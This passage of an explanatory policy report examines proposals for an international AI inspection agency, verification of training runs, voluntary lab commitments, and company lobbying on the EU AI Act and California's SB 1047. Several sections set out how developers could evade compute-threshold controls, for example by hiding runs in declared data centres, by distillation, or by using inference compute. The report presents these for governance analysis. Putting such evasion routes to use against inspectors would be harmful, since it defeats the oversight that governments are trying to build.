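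A secret data centre is therefore fairly hard to build, but hiding the secret run in a declared one would be much easier. A cloud company with a million registered chips used to answer customers' questions could switch 3% of them to the run for 100 days, and inspectors counting the chips would still find every one in its rack. The IAEA's basic method can detect diverted plutonium because less of it is left in a country's stores, but it would miss this diversion, even with perfect records, because the company would still have all its chips.

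Inspectors would have to learn what the chips were computing. They could ask for usage logs or measure how power use changes. They could also monitor network traffic, because chips that train one model together constantly exchange large amounts of data. Regular visits would also help. If inspectors came once a month, a company that wanted to finish a training run between two visits would need about 96,000 chips, and a smaller project would have to avoid detection during several inspections.

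But an inspector who saw unusual activity would still need to distinguish a banned training run from a permitted one, or from scientific work that also uses thousands of chips together. The most direct way is to examine the program and the data, which are what the company most wants to keep secret.

### The nuclear experts' objections

Several specialists in nuclear policy rejected the comparison within weeks of OpenAI's proposal. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) praised the IAEA's record, apart from its failure in Iraq, but attributed much of the agency's success to the physics of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs special materials, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, and developers increasingly design it for mass use. Afina and Lewis concluded that the IAEA's verification methods would not work for AI.

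This argument is convincing for published models, which no inspectorate could recall, but less so for new ones. Afina and Lewis acknowledged that training can require supercomputers and heavy investment, and Scher and colleagues base their case for inspection on this. AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier training takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. An agency might therefore slow the arrival of more dangerous models.

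Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, objected that states act together only after they agree on what the threat is, and he thought nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Wasil similarly notes that the atomic bombs of the Second World War had made the nuclear danger obvious.

The future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear system as the future of AI does now, and several of them doubted that anyone could prevent the bomb from spreading. Röhrlich therefore considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The founders' example shows that governments don't need certainty before they create an agency. But Röhrlich adds that governments chose the instruments they could agree on rather than the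 most reliable ones. They also took 12 years after Hiroshima to create the IAEA, and at that pace an AI agency first proposed in 2023 would open in 2035.

The experts also objected that AI has too many ordinary uses. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Stewart's article emphasises that private companies dominate AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

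Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where peaceful use ended, and that diplomats had to negotiate that boundary. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), written before OpenAI's proposal, predicts that AI inspectors will face several tasks familiar from nuclear inspection, such as tracking items with civilian and military uses across a whole country, protecting secrets and catching well-funded cheats. It also predicts that states will be less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least until they take the danger from AI more seriously.

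The argument has since become more openly about power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could strengthen a state. According to a critique from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while countries compete in AI over chips, factories, talent and energy. This seems right about the competition, but it slightly helps the case for arms control, because inspectors can count chips and factories and measure energy.

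Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was doubtful as well. In July 2026 he said that algorithms were so complex that it was almost impossible to track developments in Russia, China and the United States together. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) quotes him asking how anyone could put all of that into one bag and pretend to govern it. He preferred to work with the leading AI companies on minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom.

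### Ways around a training threshold

Even perfect inspection of training runs would miss some dangerous models, and this problem has grown since 2023. A bomb maker needs about as much plutonium now as in 1970, but an AI developer needs less computation every year to reach the same capability. If the amount falls to a third of its previous level each year, then after three years a developer could match the model from the hidden run with 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, using about 1,100 chips for 100 days. At the same price per chip, the hardware would cost $33 million instead of $900 million.

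Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. They describe many models of this size as close to the frontier of late 2025, although these two each used at most a twentieth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

Developers could also get around the rules through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. The small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with much less computation. An agency could count the computation used to train the large model towards the small one's total, but inspectors would then have to find out where the training data came from. That would be difficult if the developer had collected the answers through an ordinary customer account.

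A training threshold also does not cover the computation that a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models give better answers when they work for longer, so a developer can improve results without a larger training run. At two operations per parameter for each token, the 29,000 chips in the example could produce almost six million tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model. The real figure would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text. The owner could set thousands of copies to work on one research problem without any of this counting as training.

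An agency could respond by lowering its threshold, monitoring the chips used to serve customers, or both. Either step would bring more ordinary business under inspection and move the agency further from OpenAI's proposal, which would have left most developers alone.

### Draft treaties and the science of inspection

Scher and colleagues accept much of this downside. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. Their complete draft treaty would have a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban the frontier projects that OpenAI's proposed agency would have inspected.

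The treaty prohibits any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the old American threshold. Developers need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and can do smaller runs freely. Because better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective, the treaty also restricts research into them. Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

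The calculation for the hidden run helps to explain why that last limit is so strict. At the same speed, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. A cheat with one small cluster could therefore complete a run that should have been monitored, but could hardly finish a prohibited one soon enough for it to matter. Someone could still connect many small clusters, so the treaty also relies on intelligence agencies, sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find unregistered chips.

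Article VII in the longer text of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses the problem of knowing what chips are computing. It lets the coalition's technical body limit how chips operate, for example by restricting the numerical precision of their calculations so that inspectors can tell AI from other work. If the inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and someone must keep checking that they stay off. The commentary compares these checks to the cameras and other round-the-clock surveillance that the IAEA uses.

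Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that their proposed treaty would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, might leak secrets, and could create openings for authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. They insist on including China because they estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

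A more limited treaty might be easier to sign. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, with no limit on what either country builds. Each would have warning of what the other was doing. This is useful if each government fears a surprise, but a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival.

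Daley compares the problem with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. More inspections would have given more certainty but also more opportunities for spying. The two sides never settled the number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. With AI, the logs that prove a company is keeping its promise may also show a rival how it trains its models. Daley adds that better analysis can make this worse, since software that is good at spotting violations can also work out secrets from the same records.

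Some of the physical measures are close to standard practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of possible methods, rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years. American and Soviet negotiators included something similar in the START treaty on nuclear missiles, and data centres already have fences and cameras. International inspectors would probably point their own cameras at the chips to make sure nobody removed, added or altered any. According to the survey, some checks become difficult where a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

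Methods for checking the computation itself are at an earlier stage. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the engineers working on them as a small group. One of their companies, Amodo, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Devices on the network cables record the data going in and out, and a separate trusted computer can then repeat some of the work to check the results against what the operator declared. Amodo has a commercial interest in verification, but its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends combining such tools with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence.

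A rack holds far fewer chips than the 29,000 in the hidden run, let alone a million. Nobody has yet shown publicly that such a system works across a whole commercial data centre, resists a government determined to deceive it, or protects the secrets of both sides. Cable taps also can't find a data centre that inspectors don't know about. nacicankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls for much more work and doubts that verification alone would persuade governments to slow down. The argument for developing it anyway is that the work might take years, and leaders who suddenly became frightened of AI would not have that long. The scenario in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) similarly begins after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to change governments' minds.

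### Aviation, finance and chemical weapons

In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July 2026, Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, assess AI's capabilities and risks, and offer the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he cited global aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models, along with the IAEA.

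Aviation and finance have international standards but mostly leave enforcement to national authorities, as with the airspace bans that Ho and colleagues mentioned. In banking, national regulators enforce the Basel Committee's capital requirements. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries established in 1989, writes standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites both financial bodies to argue that formally voluntary standards can be compulsory in practice.

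This approach would solve some of the problems of an IAEA for AI. National regulators could examine their own companies' models without showing them to foreigners, and a group of willing countries could start without a treaty. Countries that refused to join might lose access to chips, cloud computing or the best models. But the approach works best on governments that want to do business abroad. A government that wanted a secret military model would not need foreign customers for it, and its own regulator would be unlikely to report it.

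Afina and Lewis suggested other models in 2023. One was the Food and Drug Administration, which could inspire gradual release with audits at each stage. Another was the International Telecommunication Union, which combines technical standards with binding radio regulations and revises them at regular conferences, a practice that would suit a compute threshold.

Wasil's comparison with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may be the most useful for the United States and China. The OPCW can send inspectors to any member state, including the great powers, and can launch a "challenge inspection" with 12 hours' notice if it suspects a violation. An AI agency with the same rights could inspect American and Chinese data centres on equal terms.

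The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a much weaker record of enforcement. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but disagreement in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria, blocked stronger measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and the organisation opened no official investigation. If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, the Security Council could not punish it, because both have a veto. The other side would have to respond on its own, most likely by restarting its largest training runs. Inspectors would mainly need to detect cheating early enough for the honest side to catch up. This would not require a world authority that could overrule a superpower, but it would require better tools than inspectors have now.

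## Did the companies act on what their leaders asked for?

Governments and companies started setting up weaker arrangements than the international institutions the leaders had called for, while experts were still debating what AI inspectors could do. Within six months of OpenAI's May 2023 post, the leading labs had made promises to the White House, founded an industry association and agreed to let governments test their next models. Nearly all of these measures were voluntary. When legislators in Brussels and California drafted binding rules, OpenAI and Google tried to weaken or block them.

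### What governments and companies built

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

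The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could therefore have released it without keeping any of the promises. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies intended to keep their promises until binding rules on the same subjects took effect.

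Also in July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association for the safe development of frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports and lets its members exchange information about risks. It is the closest thing to the coordination between leading projects that OpenAI's founders wanted, but it has never limited how fast its members' models may improve.

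In October 2023 the United Nations set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI with 39 members, including OpenAI's Mira Murati and Google's James Manyika. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and regular talks between governments. It did not recommend an agency for the time being, but left the idea open in case the risks became more serious. The General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel in August 2025, almost two years after Suleyman and Amodei asked for a similar one. Like the panel they proposed, it has no regulatory powers.

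President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further than any of these measures because it created a legal duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies. Companies that trained or planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. This was close to the registration that Altman had suggested in his written testimony, but it gave officials no power to refuse permission for training. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

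The Bletchley summit opened two days after the order. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading companies that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and gave governments no power to block a model that failed the tests.

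Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute that week to do such testing. The American one belonged to NIST, the measurement agency that Amodei had recommended to the Senate. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the American institute that let its staff test their models. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

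The table matches these measures to the nearest request that OpenAI or Altman had made in May 2023.

| Measure | Nearest request of May 2023 | What it allowed | Power to inspect or license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Companies adopt early what an agency might later require | Companies test and report on their own models | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Coordination among the leading projects | Members share information and publish guidance | No |
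| UN advisory body, October 2023 | An international authority | Experts advise governments | No |
| Reporting duty in the US executive order, October 2023 | Tracking of compute; registration | Officials demand information about large training runs | No; revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | Safety tests before release | Governments test models by agreement | No |
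| US and UK safety institutes, November 2023 | Audits by independent experts | Staff examine models that companies give them | Only by invitation |
| None | Licences for the most capable models | Nothing | No |

The empty last row is weak evidence against the companies, since only a government can issue a licence. Their conduct is easier to judge by whether they kept the promises they could keep on their own, and by what they told legislators who proposed stronger measures.

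### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models, and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

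The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta and Amazon both scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%. Inflection managed only 36.7%, which rather supports what Suleyman wrote in August 2023 about voluntary pledges being no substitute for law. (By the time of the scoring he had left to run Microsoft's consumer AI business.)

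The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that membership made them more careful, because they were also the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety reports and the most public attention. The promises also suited their business better than that of a company such as Salesforce.

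The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which was one of Amodei's main concerns in his Senate testimony. Eleven of the 16 published no evidence that they met any of the three indicators for this promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two and the other two companies met fewer, so all 16 together met at most eight of a possible 48, or about 17%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure fits the scores they describe.

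The indicator closest to inspection was whether a company shared non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, because of their memoranda with the American safety institute. Every company got credit for joining a forum where it could share information about risks, because they all belonged to the institute's consortium. But Wang and colleagues found evidence for only seven companies that their forum actually passed on such information.

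These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might have guarded its weights well but had good reasons not to disclose how. Other parts of the scoring were generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they had no models that produced any. All 16 reported what their models could do, which companies are usually willing to advertise. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the same company did something that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children for partnering with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

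OpenAI failed an indicator on whether it empowered its trust and safety teams, a question that had little to do with secrecy. Only Google and Inflection passed. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

An earlier, less formal check had similar results. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Neither study could show what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI, for instance, had hired outsiders to red-team GPT-4 before it made them.

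By 2024 the leading labs had also made a more ambitious promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework for testing new models for catastrophic capabilities and taking stronger precautions when a model crossed a set threshold. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. These frameworks resemble the safety standards that OpenAI's founders wanted an agency to enforce, but each company writes its own standard and decides whether it has met it. Amodei admitted this weakness in an August 2024 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warning that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their frameworks or test results (Anthropic, 2024).

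### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The European Union was further ahead with binding AI law than any American legislature. Its AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and holds "high-risk" systems to strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In 2022 European lawmakers were considering putting general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 in that category because customers could use them for almost anything.

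OpenAI opposed classing general-purpose AI systems as high-risk under the EU's proposed AI Act, according to documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that three OpenAI employees raised this concern with European Commission officials in June 2022. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, which stated that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though people might use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that used AI for risky purposes, such as hiring, rather than on the developer of the underlying model.

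OpenAI made several requests in the white paper.

- It wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI thought the Act's rules on labelling AI content were enough.
- It wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check or writing job descriptions.
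- It wanted to be able to change a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain the amendment on human-like content. It also no longer treated general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, and created a separate category for "foundation models", whose developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose any copyrighted training material. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought this "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who also read the white paper for TIME, concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for".

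The companies got what they asked for, but it is less clear how much OpenAI contributed to that. It was then a fairly small company arguing alongside Microsoft and Google, and ChatGPT changed the debate two months after the white paper. The foundation-model category was partly a response to systems like ChatGPT, and it imposed duties that OpenAI would not have had under the Commission's original plan.

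OpenAI said in its defence that European policymakers had asked for its views. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the white paper had described how the company deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that OpenAI supported its goal. The company had also supported the new category for foundation models. The white paper came eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licences, so he may have changed his mind after seeing GPT-4 and the public reaction to ChatGPT.

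His behaviour on tour makes this harder to believe. On 24 May 2023, two days after OpenAI had proposed an international inspectorate, Altman told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. On 26 May he retracted this and wrote that the company had no plans to leave. His condition had been that OpenAI would try to comply and fail, so he was not quite threatening to break off relations with a regulator he disliked. But coming from the maker of the world's best-known AI product, the remark put pressure on lawmakers whether or not he meant it to.

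Leufer objected most to OpenAI's suggestion that its own precautions made a high-risk label unnecessary. The company had described its filters, usage rules and detection tools at length and called its approach "industry-leading". Leufer thought that if the precautions were so good, the law could make them a minimum for everyone, and that OpenAI was refusing this. A company can have a reasonable basis for refusing, because safety practices change quickly and a statute may lock in outdated methods. But a European Commission source with direct knowledge of the discussions told Perrigo that OpenAI had not explained "what good regulation should look like".

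The Act became law in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%". The powers that OpenAI's founders wanted for an IAEA-like agency included testing models and restricting their deployment. The Commission now has both powers in one large market, under a law that OpenAI had asked officials to loosen.

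### California's SB 1047

The lab leaders had a chance to support a California bill much closer to their own proposals. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Both houses had passed it by 29 August. It covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and expensive adaptations of such models.

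The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), imposed most of its duties before training even began. A developer had to

- protect the model against theft and misuse,
- be able to shut down the model and every copy it controlled,
- write a safety and security protocol, including tests for the risk of "critical harm", and publish a version with secrets removed, and
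- name senior staff responsible for following the protocol.

Critical harm meant, for example, mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, the developer could not release it. From 2026, an outside auditor would check each year whether the developer was obeying the law. Developers would also have to report safety incidents and could not punish employees who reported violations. The state's attorney general could sue violators.

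SB 1047 included the tests, audits and threshold that Altman had asked senators for in May 2023, though it based the threshold on compute and cost. It did not include the licences he had asked for. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the definition of a covered model, but not the models themselves. Each company would choose its own tests and judge the results, and could be sued if it had been careless. On most points, the bill was milder than the law Altman had described to the Senate.

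**OpenAI** opposed California's SB 1047. In a letter to state senator Scott Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). He gave two main reasons. First, chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, for which federal agencies have the expertise, and states would compete with those agencies for the few people who understand the risks. Second, a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers and companies out of California, which would weaken the American lead over China.

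Kwon listed federal efforts that OpenAI supported instead. They included the executive order, the White House commitments and three bills in Congress. One of the bills would have given the American safety institute the backing of Congress, another would have widened researchers' access to computing power, and the third was about AI education. These were reasonable bills, but none of them would have made OpenAI pass a test or submit to an audit. (Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which is not something a company can do. The order's reporting duty would disappear five months later.)

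Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to giving state officials responsibility for weapons risks. But he did not name a test, audit or shutdown rule that OpenAI would have found unreasonable. Two former OpenAI researchers also criticised the company's opposition in their own letter, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

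Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, believed the bill might have prevented a breach of the company's safety procedures. He alleged that in 2022 Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as saying he did not think OpenAI "should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately". OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees who raised concerns.

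**Anthropic** changed its position as the bill changed. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written but would support an amended version. It agreed that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it wanted to remove a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and most of the state's power to act before any harm had happened. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, but the state would not prescribe its contents. If a catastrophe followed, a poor protocol would make the developer more likely to be liable.

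Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew the best practices. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might easily require the wrong things. It also asked for smaller changes, such as 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and narrower whistleblower protections.

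Legislators accepted some of this. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, but kept the audits, the 72-hour deadline and broad protection for whistleblowers. On 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this". He thought the burden on companies like Anthropic would be manageable. In response to OpenAI's main argument, he wrote that the federal government might in theory handle these risks best, but he was concerned that Congress would not act in time.

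Google and Meta opposed the bill. Google said it would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said it would require companies "to meet standards that don’t exist" and would place unrealistic obligations on those who publish open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

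Sherman's first complaint resembles Anthropic's worry about immature science. His other complaint has some merit too. The final bill's shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off a model running on someone else's computer. But Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not enable a catastrophe, which is difficult once anyone can download the weights. Whether this burden is a flaw in the bill or its purpose depends on how dangerous the most powerful open models are.

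Companies and associations in the wider industry used the voluntary commitments as an argument against the law, although OpenAI's founders had presented voluntary action a year earlier as a first step towards binding rules. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged members of the Assembly to vote no. It pointed out that many of the Chamber's members had already signed the White House commitments, and it called for a national approach.

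### Why Newsom refused to sign

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, for reasons rather different from those of OpenAI and the other companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so a large model doing something trivial would face strict rules while a small one making critical decisions would face none.

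Newsom complained partly that the bill covered too little, while the companies had mostly complained that it required too much. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His criticism of thresholds would apply equally to Altman's federal licence, since the bill and the licence both depended on singling out the most capable models.

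A weakness in his argument is that a law covering only some dangerous models still reduces the danger from those. He did not propose a replacement that covered the rest, although he promised to keep working on one. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, but the audits and incident reports in SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence.

It is hard to say how much the companies' opposition contributed to Newsom's veto. He did not mention their letters, but he stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, so he had political reasons to veto it apart from OpenAI's opposition. Hinton and Bengio had supported it. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener took some comfort that the debate had forced the major labs "to get specific"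 about the protections they could offer.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the US federal government, and OpenAI's spending rose each year from 2023 to 2025. It began in 2023 with $260,000, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). It spent $1.76 million in 2024, according to Tech Edition (2025), and $2.99 million in 2025, according to Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories*.

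Sources disagree about how much Anthropic spent on lobbying in 2023, its first year of lobbying. Tech Edition gives $280,000, while Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $210,000. By 2025 Anthropic had slightly overtaken OpenAI, spending $3.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

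| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $210,000 or $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | $2.99 million | $3.1 million |
| First half of 2026 | about $2.2 million | over $3.5 million |

The 2026 figures combine two quarterly reports from Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Both companies still spent much less than the older technology firms. In the same six months, Meta spent about $13.1 million, more than twice as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together, and Google spent about $6.5 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

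These totals show how much the companies cared about federal policy, but not what they asked for. A company's total would be the same whether it spent the money demanding a licence or opposing one. Anthropic's lobbying subjects in early 2026 included military procurement and the acceptable uses of its models, over which it was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and later export controls and AI safety standards. Axios lists copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing among OpenAI's subjects. The table also leaves out state and EU lobbying, so it does not count OpenAI's work on SB 1047 or the AI Act.

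Political donations are now a larger expense than lobbying. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The donors it names include OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman and Brockman. Some of the companies favour more oversight, according to an article by the Project On Government Oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, therefore overstated the case when he told the organisation that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

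### Does opposing a law contradict asking for one?

The lab leaders never promised to support every AI law, so their opposition to a particular bill contradicts their appeals only if the bill did roughly what they had asked for and their objection to it would not also have defeated their own proposals.

By this standard, OpenAI's white paper on the AI Act only slightly contradicts Altman's appeals. OpenAI didn't want the EU to treat GPT-3 as high-risk, which is consistent with Altman's wanting strict rules in 2023 only for models far more capable than GPT-4. But the two positions conflict over method. In 2022 OpenAI wanted regulators to look at how customers used a model, while Altman told senators that some models were dangerous enough to need a licence whatever their use. A capability threshold would reconcile the two, but Perrigo doesn't report that OpenAI suggested one to the EU.

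OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with Altman's requests. The bill applied only to very expensive models, spared small companies, and required tests and audits of the kind he had requested. Kwon's objection was about which government should regulate, which is a legitimate principle. Altman had asked for a national agency, not a Californian one, and 50 different sets of state rules for frontier models would be a real nuisance.

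But the objection is only as good as the federal alternative. In August 2024 Congress was not close to passing a law that would license or test frontier models, and OpenAI had not endorsed one in Kwon's letter. In practice, legislators had a choice between a state law and no binding law at all, and OpenAI preferred no law. It could have asked California for a clause under which the state law would lapse once Congress acted. The White House commitments worked in much this way, since the companies meant to follow them only until regulation took over. Kwon proposed no such clause, nor any other amendment. (OpenAI endorsed several state and federal bills in 2026.)

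Anthropic's record is mixed. In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release. He recommended compulsory tests even though he called the science of testing immature that year. A year later, Anthropic retreated considerably by asking California not to enforce the content of its safety protocols until after a disaster. But it also proposed detailed amendments to the California bill, got about half of them, and told the governor that the bill was probably worth having even without the rest. If Anthropic had only wanted to look cooperative, it could have used the amendments it didn't get as an excuse to oppose the bill.

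Google and Meta contradicted themselves less, mainly because they had asked for less. Google had told the Commerce Department in 2023 that it preferred existing regulators to a new one, and SB 1047 would have created a new board. Hassabis had signed the extinction statement, which did not commit him or Google to any policy. Meta had opposed this kind of regulation from the start, so its letter to Wiener was consistent with its leaders' public statements.

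## How did the leaders' positions change from 2024 to 2026?

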